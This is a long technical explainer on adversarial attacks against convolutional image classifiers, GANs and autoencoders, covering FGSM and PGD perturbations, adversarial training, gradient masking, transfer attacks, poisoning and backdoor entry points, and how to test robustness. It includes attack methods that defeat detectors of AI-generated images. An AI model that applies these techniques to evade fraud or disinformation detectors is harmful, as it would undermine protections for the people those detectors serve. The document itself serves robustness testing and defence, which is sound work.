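# How generative adversarial networks and convolutional classifiers can be manipulated, and how to test and defend them

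## What it means to manipulate a classifier and a generator

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to something the network depends on, such as its input, training data or weights, that makes it produce an output its owner does not want. Most early research was on image classifiers, which assign a label such as "panda" to a picture. Research on generators, which output an image or other data, started later. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, a 2021 survey by Sun, Zhu and colleagues, found only seven papers on manipulating a generative model's input and two on corrupting its training.

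### An architecture and a way of training

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is defined by its architecture and a generative adversarial network (GAN) by how it is trained, so asking which is easier to fool compares unlike things. A CNN scans an image with small learned filters, each covering a few neighbouring pixels at a time. In a GAN, a generator learns alongside a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell real data from the generator's output. This method can be used with different architectures, including convolutional ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and tried two versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. One used fully connected layers, where every unit receives the whole image, and the other used a convolutional discriminator with a "deconvolutional" generator.

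Convolutional networks became the standard design for image GANs. *Generative AI in Depth* (Yazdani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) credits the Deep Convolutional GAN (DCGAN) with making training much more stable. DCGAN dropped the fully connected hidden layers and used learned filters to shrink images in the discriminator and enlarge them in the generator. Ten years after DCGAN, *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) still describes the usual image GAN as a pair of deep convolutional networks.

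It is more useful to contrast classifiers with generators than CNNs with GANs, because classifiers and generators fail in different ways and both can be convolutional. But Sun and colleagues compare GANs with CNNs in a table, though a system can be both, and a table by Yazdani and colleagues lists GPT-4, a language model, as a GAN. A GAN's discriminator is a classifier with two labels, "real" and "generated", so attacks on classifiers apply to it too. However, most systems drop the discriminator after training, so attackers rarely encounter one in deployment.

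### The training game

A generator $G$ starts from a latent vector $z$, a list of numbers that the training program draws at random from a fixed distribution $p_z$, usually a Gaussian. It turns $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the pair on this objective:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

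The first term is high when $D$ gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated images a probability near 0. Training alternates between adjusting the weights of $D$ to raise $V$ and adjusting the weights of $G$ to lower it. The original experiments took one generator step after each discriminator step. Early in training, generated images are so poor that $D$ rejects them with near certainty, so the second term flattens and gives the generator almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point and a much stronger gradient early on.

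They also proved what the game converges to under ideal conditions. For a fixed generator whose images follow the distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

With that discriminator, $V$ reaches its minimum of $-\log 4$ only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, and $D$ then outputs ½ for every image. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real GANs can diverge or suffer mode collapse, where many latent vectors lead to nearly the same image. Huang and colleagues measured mode collapse on StackedMNIST, a test set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. The classic objective, with two penalties on the discriminator's gradient, recovered 693 kinds. Their own objective, which compares each generated image with a real one instead of scoring it alone, recovered all 1,000 with the same penalties.

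"Adversarial" in the name refers to this game between two networks on the same developer's machine, not to an outside attacker, and winning the game gives no protection against one. $V$ is an average over latent vectors drawn from $p_z$. A generator can score well on that average and still turn some vectors into garbage, and vectors that $p_z$ would almost never produce carry almost no weight in it. An attacker who can choose $z$ can search for both kinds of vector.

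### Generators that take an image as input

Some generative models also have an encoder, a network that compresses an input image into a latent vector. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds an image from that vector. The standard example is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

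The encoder defines $q(z|x)$, a distribution over latent vectors for the image $x$, and the decoder defines $p(x|z)$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the encoder's distribution close to a fixed one, so that after training, a random draw from the fixed distribution also decodes to a plausible image. A VAE therefore has two inputs that an attacker can manipulate, the image that enters the encoder and the vector that enters the decoder.

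Image translation turns one image into another, such as a face into the same face with different hair. A translator can be a GAN whose generator takes an image instead of the random vector, or along with it. Yazdani and colleagues cite the conditional GAN of Isola and colleagues, which was trained on street scenes, building façades, edge drawings and map data, as well as GANs that remove haze from photographs. Many translators have an encoder–decoder structure. To an attacker, a translator differs from an image classifier only in its output, since both take an image as input.

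### Where GANs remain in 2026

Diffusion models start from noise and remove it over many steps. Autoregressive models produce an image piece by piece, each piece conditioned on the ones before. Together they have replaced GANs as the default for high-quality image synthesis on large servers. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026) matches model families to seven areas of application and finds diffusion and autoregressive models well suited to content generation in the cloud and to medical imaging where fine structure matters. GANs keep an advantage where time or memory is short, because they generate an image in a single pass. The paper puts the time limit at about 150 milliseconds for autonomous vehicles and below 20 milliseconds for virtual and augmented reality headsets, and notes that mobile and edge devices typically have 4 to 16 GB of memory.

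GANs trail diffusion and autoregressive models in image quality by less than the field's shift away from GANs suggests. Quality is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. On ImageNet photographs at 256×256 pixels, Tselepi and colleagues report an FID of 2.32 for the best GAN, which has 166 million parameters. The best diffusion model scores 0.22 lower but needs 3 billion parameters, and the best autoregressive model scores 1.55 with 943 million. The researchers conclude that GANs are the only family that is an option in all seven areas. This conclusion concerns feasibility; they did not count deployed systems. They also say the field has "largely abandoned" the architectures that suit the other five areas.

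A tester is perhaps more likely to find GAN training in a system that isn't called a GAN. Many image generators work on a compressed code and use a tokenizer to convert images to that code and back. According to *Accelerating Diffusion Decoders via Multi-Scale Sampling and One-Step Distillation* (2026), the decoders of conventional tokenizers learn from pixel-level or GAN-style objectives, although newer diffusion decoders can do without the GAN objective. *Semantically Steerable Image Tokenization* (2026) describes a tokenizer whose second training stage uses eight PatchGAN discriminators, which score patches of an image separately. Audio systems also use GAN training. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) trains its audio codec with discriminators that work at eight spectral resolutions, and *A Survey of Advancing Audio Super-Resolution and Bandwidth Extension* (2026) lists GANs among the model families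 that restore missing high frequencies in recordings.

*Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN, the model of Huang and colleagues, to generate embryo images, and calls it one of the most "robust" GAN variants. "Robust" here means that training converges and doesn't describe resistance to attack, so readers of GAN papers have to check which sense is meant.

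### Perturbations, budgets and attacker knowledge

Classifiers, like GANs, learn from an average. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the expected loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ over images $x$ with correct labels $y$, and again the attacker needs only an exception. An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to the input, computed to make the network fail. To say what "small" means, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fix in advance a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations. Their choice, and still a common one, is

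$$\mathcal{S} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

so that no pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers write the budget as a fraction of that range. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for classifiers that detect AI-generated images, uses 16/255 and 32/255, which let every colour value shift by about 6% and 13% of its range.

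The budget only roughly captures whether a person would mind the change. A slight rotation leaves a photograph the same to any viewer but exceeds almost every per-pixel budget. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave better notions of similarity to later work. A tester can also infer little about a larger budget from a result at a smaller one, so a robustness figure should be reported with its $\varepsilon$.

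Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the processing around it, such as a resizing or compression step that could remove part of a perturbation. A black-box attacker can only send queries and observe outputs. In a transfer attack, which is one black-box method, the attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute model and hopes it works on the real one. Papers use these terms differently. Sun and colleagues, for instance, use "partial black-box" for an attacker who lacks a generative model's weights but can access more than its outputs, such as the latent vector, which has no counterpart for a classifier.

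### Two ways to compute a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If we approximate the loss near $x$ by a straight line, $L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L$, this step produces the largest increase possible within the budget, $\varepsilon\sum_i|\partial L/\partial x_i|$. The sum has one term for each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image, so shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the method, attributes networks' vulnerability to this near-linearity and gives the example of a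 panda that the GoogLeNet classifier labels a gibbon after one step. To get a particular wrong label $t$, the attacker flips the sign of the step and lowers the loss for $t$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives this targeted form as $x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t))$.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea with smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

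$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed set. For a per-pixel budget, this means clipping any value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow a curved loss surface where FGSM's straight-line approximation is inaccurate. It requires one gradient computation per step.

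To test whether PGD finds the worst perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated perturbations with higher loss could still exist. A network that withstands PGD has therefore passed a demanding test, but this doesn't prove that it is robust.

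### Adversarial training, gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The same authors turned the attack into a training method. Adversarial training replaces the average loss with the average of the worst loss inside the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In practice the training program runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights using the perturbed versions. The formula has a minimum outside and a maximum inside, like the GAN objective, but the maximum is over perturbations of the input rather than the weights of a discriminator. *Voxtral TTS* uses the heading "Adversarial Training" for its discriminators. This is normal usage among people who build generators, but a security reviewer would be wrong to take it as evidence of a hardened model. From here on, "adversarial training" means training on perturbed inputs.

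Gradient masking can also make a defence look stronger than it is. It occurs when a defence hides useful gradients, for instance by making the loss surface flat or jagged around each image, so that FGSM and PGD get no good direction even though harmful perturbations still exist nearby. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a case in which networks trained on FGSM examples resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones. This result is suspicious because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box test that appears weaker has failed to find perturbations that exist. In that case, adding a random step to FGSM was enough to get past the defence.

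The remedy is to test a defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of that defence. Defense-GAN, for example, uses purification, passing an input through a generative model to remove any perturbation before the classifier receives it. An attack that ignored this step would have overstated its robustness, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a later method broke Defense-GAN by searching for the worst case among the images a generative model can produce.

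### What counts as failure

A classifier's failures are easy to count because each test image has a known correct label, so "gibbon" is clearly wrong for a panda. The tester attacks images that the classifier labels correctly, keeping each attack within the budget, and counts how many labels change. In a targeted attack, the tester counts only the images that receive the attacker's chosen label. The tester still has to choose the budget and the attack.

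A generator has no correct label, but FGSM and PGD can still be used against it because both work with any differentiable score in place of $L$. The hard part is choosing that score. Sun and colleagues count a generative model as broken when it produces the intended kind of output at low quality, produces something the attacker picked beforehand, or produces output that no longer resembles the original. These outcomes call for different measures, and an attack can succeed on one measure and fail on another.

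The simplest measure of the attack's effect is the distance between the output with the perturbation and the output without it, $d(G(x+\delta),\,G(x))$. This assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same unperturbed input. That is often true for GANs, since many of those used for audio restoration, and the conventional image decoders described above, are deterministic once trained. If a model draws fresh noise on every run, its output varies even without an attack, so the tester must fix the random numbers or compare the attack's effect with the ordinary variation between runs. The choice of $d$ also matters. A mean squared difference over pixels penalises a sideways shift of one pixel, which no one would notice, but hardly increases when the eye colour changes in a portrait, which might be the attack's goal.

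If the attacker wants a particular result, closeness to that target is the better measure. Sun and colleagues write the attacker's loss for a latent vector as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{evasion}} = D\big(x_{\text{target}},\,G(z)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

where $D$ now stands for a distance between images and has nothing to do with the discriminator. The second term keeps $z$ looking like an ordinary random draw, in case the defender checks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The target can be an out-domain example, an output far outside the kind of data the generator learned to produce, such as a shoe from a generator of portraits.

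A third option is to check whether the output contains something the system must never show. This restores a yes-or-no count, but human raters are slow, and an automatic content filter is itself a classifier, open to the same perturbations as any other. An attack optimised against the filter may make it flag outputs that don't contain the forbidden content.

Converting a distance into a success rate requires a threshold, and a looser threshold gives a higher rate for the same outputs. This makes published success rates for generators hard to compare, even when the attack budgets match. FID compares large collections of images, so it cannot grade a single attacked output and may hardly change if a model produces the wrong output for one rare input. Generators also produce bad images without an attacker, so a fair test includes a control that applies the same measure to the same inputs, with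 random noise of the same size in place of the computed perturbation.

### Where an attacker can get in

Attacks on the input happen while the system is running, but other attacks happen earlier. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants chosen examples in the training data, either to degrade the model in general or to install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker with access to the weights can install a backdoor directly and then offer the model for download. Sun and colleagues treat theft of training data or of the model itself as a separate goal, but the table below covers only attacks that change what a model outputs.

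| Entry point | What the attacker must control | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Image into a classifier | The pixels of the input, within a budget; also the weights, query access or a substitute model, to compute the perturbation | The label changes, or becomes the one the attacker chose |
| Image into a generator | The pixels of the picture to be compressed or translated, with the same means of computing a perturbation | The output moves past a set distance from the unperturbed output, comes within a set distance of a target, or stays so close to the input that no edit takes place |
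| Latent vector | The vector itself or the source of the random numbers, plus gradients or queries to guide the search; the vector must pass as a normal draw if the system checks | The generator produces the attacker's target, an out-domain example or forbidden content |
| Training data | Some of the examples the developer trains on; for a backdoor, also a way to present the trigger later | Output gets worse in general, or the trigger brings out the planted behaviour while other inputs give normal results |
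| Weights | The model file or the training process, for example as the publisher of a ready-made model | The model passes its new owner's ordinary tests and gives the attacker's output when the trigger appears |

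## Measuring how easily a convolutional classifier is fooled

### The first experiments

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network labelled correctly and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. The optimiser kept finding changes that worked and were too small to see. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on different images, so a flaw in one particular set of weights could not explain the errors.

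In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks can be fooled because they are too close to linear. An early guess, made a year before, was that networks are so nonlinear that pockets of error remain between the images they learn from. The paper's evidence for linearity was that FGSM fooled the tested networks in a single step. Adding FGSM examples to the training data, an early form of adversarial training, made a network more resistant to that attack.

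### Why tiny changes add up

The linearity argument is easiest to follow with numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, so a network receives 3,072 inputs, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Take a unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and suppose the weights have an average size of 0.1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. All the changes then push the sum in the same direction:

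$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255}\times 3{,}072\times 0.1\approx 9.6$$

No colour value has changed by more than about 3% of its range. But if the sum is the difference between a classifier's scores for two labels, a shift of 9.6 multiplies the odds of one label over the other by $e^{9.6}$, or about 15,000.

Random noise of the same size shifts the weighted sum far less than an attack does, because its changes to the inputs mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and the noise moves each input up or down by 8/255 at random, the sum typically shifts by $\frac{8}{255}\times 0.1\times\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 0.17$, about 55 times less than under attack. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so for a 224×224 colour image it is about 388. A classifier that handles grainy photographs well may therefore still fail under attack.

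Each first-layer unit in a convolutional network receives only part of the image. A filter that covers 3×3 pixels has 27 inputs, and with the same weights and budget its sum can shift by less than 0.1. The argument therefore has to apply to the whole network, with the gradient of the final score in place of the weights, and it holds only as far as that score changes linearly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how far that is. If the score were exactly linear, ten small steps would fool the network no more often than one large step with the same budget. With a budget of 16/255, one FGSM step fooled a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 49.2% of images, while ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%.

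### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that images contain faint patterns that predict the correct label but that people do not notice. A classifier learns these patterns because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can alter them without visibly changing the image.

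In their main experiment, they perturbed images towards a wrong label, for example by altering a picture of a dog until a network labelled it "cat". They then filed the picture under "cat" and trained a new network only on such images. To a person, the labels in this training set look wrong. But the new network did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the perturbations must have carried some real information about cats.

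Linearity explains why small changes have large effects, why noise is mostly harmless and why an attacker can do so much with one gradient. It doesn't explain as well why separately trained networks fail on the same images, although Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested that they learn similar weights. The feature account explains this directly, since networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar patterns. It also predicts that making a network robust will reduce its accuracy, because a network that ignores the faint patterns has less information to work with. I see no conflict between the two accounts, since linearity is about how a perturbation's effects accumulate and the feature account is about what the network responds to.

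### Running the test

The tester should first fix the perturbation budget, because accuracy under attack falls steeply as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for a small convolutional network with PGD-based adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 46.95% at 8/255 but only 11.48% at 32/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing among the ten labels. A larger budget can also reveal differences between defences that score similarly at a smaller one. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, PGD training scored 23.78% at 8/255, and a one-step method that needs less computation scored 22.68%. At 32/255, PGD training still scored 4.13%, while the one-step method scored zero.

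The attack should take many steps and need little tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack, which combines white-box and black-box attacks. A comparison in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* lists AutoAttack's settings as four attacks with 100 iterations and five restarts. The defence succeeds on an image only if the classifier labels it correctly after every attack. The gradient attacks adjust their own step size, so a tester can't make a defence look strong by choosing a poor one. The black-box attack uses no gradients, which helps expose gradient masking.

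Weaker attacks make a classifier look more robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a typical set of tests on the same networks: FGSM, PGD with 20 and with 100 steps, another many-step attack and AutoAttack. For one defended convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack ranges from 62.29% to 49.10%, depending on the test. Shortcuts in testing also raise scores, but by less. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, along with other shortcuts to reduce computing time, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

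Even a full AutoAttack run gives only an upper limit on robustness, because an adaptive attack may find perturbations that AutoAttack misses. The leaderboard is meant to exclude defences that rely on gradient masking, but someone testing their own system can't assume it has been screened this way and should write an adaptive attack.

The report should then give accuracy under attack next to clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images). It should also include the clean accuracy of an undefended model, which most papers leave out. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the example of a defended model with 84% clean accuracy. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell whether the defence lowered clean accuracy by two points or ten, and some products might tolerate only the smaller drop.

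### The best scores so far

Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with undefended ones. The most robust model for each of three data sets was as follows.

| Data and budget | Most robust model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy of the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (convolutional) | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
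| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (convolutional) | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L (transformer) | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

These are the highest scores on that leaderboard, but its newest entry is from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere. The ImageNet test also limits perturbations to half the size allowed for CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the best model mislabels about 6 images in 100 without an attack and about 25 with one. This is far better than an undefended network, which an attacker with full access can fool almost every time. But that error rate is still high for a system someone has a reason to attack, and the attacker only needs to send the images the model mislabels.

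Part of the gap between robust models and the best undefended model comes from architecture, since robust models often use older designs. Bunzel compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a closely related architecture, and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons across the whole study use a related architecture because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average difference is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and falls to 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

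Robust models now lose less clean accuracy than they used to. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%. But none of the 184 models with a matched baseline beats that baseline by as much as half a percentage point. This fits the feature account's prediction that robustness reduces accuracy, and Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues, who found in a theoretical analysis that the trade-off is inherent. Still, the shrinking loss suggests that at least part of it came from immature training methods.

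The table doesn't show whether convolutional networks are easier to fool than transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them. A transformer leads on ImageNet and convolutional networks lead on both CIFAR sets, but the models also differ in size and training. Undefended models are easier to compare. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the basic ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, and an attack designed for transformers fooled ViT, a standard transformer, on 99.8%. Choosing one architecture over the other therefore doesn't protect a model from an attacker who knows its weights.

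### Attacks computed on another model

Most attackers don't have the weights of the system they want to fool, so the last part of the test measures transfer. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and ran them under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 16/255. In most tests they computed the perturbations on ResNet-50 and tried them on three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defended systems. The table gives the share of images that each model mislabelled.

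| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 32.8–54.6% | 11.9–19.4% | 40.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 17.7–36.5% | 7.5–15.7% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 37.4–57.9% | 14.5–28.1% | 40.6% |
| Strongest attack in the review | 99.8% | 98.6–98.8% | 90.6–97.1% | 60.9% |

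The plain ten-step attack fools ResNet-50 almost every time, but it fools other networks less often than a single-step attack does. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit details of ResNet-50 that other networks don't share. Attacks that avoid these details fool other networks more often. The best attack for a white-box test may therefore be a poor choice for a transfer test, and a tester needs to run both.

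Transformers look much safer than convolutional networks under the three simpler attacks, but the strongest attack almost removes the difference. Some models also seem to be easier to fool regardless of which model the perturbation was computed on. A perturbation computed on ViT, a transformer, fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 80.3% of images, but fooled PiT, another transformer, on only 61.3%.

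Using several substitute models helps the attacker. When the researchers computed the momentum attack on four convolutional networks at once, its success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% against ViT, and from 28.1% to 65.3% against the transformer Swin.

Transfer is much harder when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. One targeted attack had a success rate of 100% on ResNet-50 but 6.2% on VGG-16 and 0.9% on ViT. Against the adversarially trained model, every targeted attack in the review succeeded at most 0.3% of the time except one, which reached 45.2%. A defender who tested only the others would have concluded that the model was almost immune.

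### How transfer results mislead

The success rates in the table count every wrong label, including those a model would have given without an attack. This probably explains why the success rate against the adversarially trained model stays close to 40% for the first three attacks, regardless of their effect on the other models. Much of that 40% would then be the model's error rate on clean images. A tester can avoid the problem by attacking only images that the model labels correctly, or by reporting the error rate on clean images next to the rate under attack.

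Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks fail to beat an earlier one when all are run under the same conditions. Two of the newer attacks averaged 36.3% and 39.9% across all the models, compared with 52.7% for the earlier one. So a defence that resists a recent attack may not have been tested against a strong one.

The choice of model weights can also distort results. The newer standard ResNet weights in the torchvision software library are more robust than the old ones because they come from training with more varied images. Attack success rates on the old weights may therefore overstate the risk to a system built with the new ones.

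Some papers also measure perturbations in memory, with more precision than an image file can store. A real attacker usually has to save the image, which rounds each colour value to a whole number. In *RAID*, saving the perturbed images as PNG files changed the attack's success by at most half a percentage point. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly, but JPEG compression changes them, so this result doesn't carry over to JPEG.

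### Detectors of AI-generated images

People use detectors of AI-generated images to combat fraud and disinformation, so attackers have a reason to fool them. *RAID* covers seven detectors. Four are convolutional: two based on ResNet-50, one that examines patches of 9×9 pixels, and one based on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. The other three use features from CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions. The test images were real photographs and the output of four text-to-image diffusion models. Most of the published detectors did poorly on these images even without an attack, so the researchers retrained four of them first.

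Each detector's score, the AUROC, is the chance that the detector ranks a random AI-generated image as more likely to be generated than a random real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A white-box attack at 16/255 reduced the score to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. The scores fell far below 0.5 because the attack perturbed both real and generated images, causing the detectors to rank them in reverse order.

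Attacks computed on one detector transferred mostly to detectors with the same type of architecture. Perturbations from one CLIP-based detector lowered the AUROC of the other two CLIP-based detectors by at least 77.6%, but that of the two ResNet detectors by at most 5.5%. An attack on either ResNet detector lowered the other's AUROC by more than 93%. Shared training data can't explain this pattern, because the researchers had retrained both ResNet detectors and one of the CLIP-based ones on the same data, and attacks between the two architectures still lowered the AUROC by less than 10%.

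Architecture doesn't fully explain this either. Attacks on the ResNet detectors lowered the ConvNeXt detector's scores by 90.8% and 65.9%, but attacks on ConvNeXt lowered the ResNet detectors' scores by only 7.7% and 3.6%. A tester who tries just one substitute model could easily pick one that makes the system look safe.

With an ensemble attack, the attacker doesn't have to guess the target detector's family. The researchers averaged the loss over six detectors, computed one perturbation against all of them and tested it on the seventh. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the held-out detector's AUROC fell by between 54.7% and 97.6%. The patch-based detector was the most resistant, but it was also the least accurate of the seven on unperturbed images, at 63%.

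This test somewhat favors the attacker, because the six known detectors usually include one related to the seventh. The researchers therefore also attacked all seven together and tested the resulting images on nine other detectors. Four of these, which the researchers had built from other pretrained networks, lost 12.6% to 27.7% of their AUROC at 16/255. The other five, recent detectors from other research groups, lost 20.0% to 81.1%, with one of them, DDA, falling from 0.93 to 0.34.

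The smaller drops can't be attributed to the attack without a noise control. On the original seven detectors, random noise lowered the AUROC by 9.8% to 15.9% on average, depending on the budget, while the ensemble attack lowered it by 64.8% to 86.8%. The attack clearly caused the large drops. If a detector loses only 12.6%, the tester would have to run the same noise on that detector to see whether the attack was responsible.

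The budgets are also large enough to affect how the images look. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the perturbed images averaged 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. The researchers recommend the benchmark as a quick first test to rule out new detectors that aren't robust. A detector that passes might still fail against an attack designed for it.

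### Detectors that rebuild the image

A diffusion model can usually rebuild a generated image more accurately than a real photograph, so another group of detectors passes an image through all or part of such a model and measures the error. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them: DIRE, which compares the pixels before and after; LaRE², which measures the error in the model's compressed code; and AEROBLADE, which uses only the encoder and decoder. Each detector was paired with four image generators, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images per generator. A 100-step attack at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all twelve combinations to nearly 0%.

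They then assumed an attacker who knew neither the detection method nor the generator that produced the detector's training images. Average accuracy was between 49.27% and 52.04% because the detectors had started to give every image the same label, which yields 50% on a test set that is half real and half generated. A detector that labels everything "real" lets every fake through, while one that labels everything "generated" catches every fake but also flags every genuine photograph. Both have the same accuracy as random guessing on such a test set, so a tester should report the error rates for real and generated images separately.

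Jiang and colleagues trace the weakness to the size of the signal. If $\phi(x)$ is the reconstruction error that the detector extracts from image $x$, the relative effect of an attack is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

For DIRE, the average was close to 0.9, so the perturbation changed the signal by almost its full size. We would expect this from the feature account of adversarial examples. People can no longer reliably tell good generated images from photographs, so a detector has to rely on traces that people don't see, and an attacker can alter those traces without visibly changing the image. A detector may have little else to use, whereas an animal classifier can do without faint patterns and still use the shape of the ears.

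Adversarial training barely protected DIRE. Its accuracy under attack was 0% for three generators and 3.4% for the fourth, and its accuracy on unperturbed images dropped to between 64.4% and 85.6%. LaRE², for which $\rho$ was lower, reached 23.1% to 38.5% under attack for three generators. Purifying the images first did not solve the problem either, because it removed the traces the detectors need and cut DIRE's accuracy on unperturbed images to 62.8%.

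The exception was LaRE² on images from FLUX, a recent generator, where adversarial training gave 90.3% accuracy under attack and 98.1% otherwise. This robustness might be real, since $\rho$ was also low for these images. But LaRE² adds random noise to the compressed code before it measures the error, and this can cause gradient masking. A tester should repeat the attack with gradients averaged over many draws of the noise before relying on the 90.3% figure.

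## Testing generators that compress and rebuild an image

An attacker who perturbs an image before it enters a VAE or another autoencoder (an encoder and decoder that together rebuild their input) aims to produce a wrong picture rather than a wrong label. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) compared three such attacks in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* and described a situation in which they would matter.

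### The sender and the receiver

Suppose two people exchange pictures over a slow connection. Both have the same VAE, so the sender transmits only each picture's latent vector, and the receiver's decoder rebuilds the picture. An attacker has a copy of the VAE but can't alter the transmitted data. The attacker publishes a web page with a picture of a kitten, perturbed so that its latent vector decodes to a different image, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's account. If the sender passes on the kitten picture, the receiver sees the request instead.

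Attackers have the same opportunity when images are compressed for storage. If a surveillance system compresses its video before other software analyses it, that software may analyse pictures that the attacker chose.

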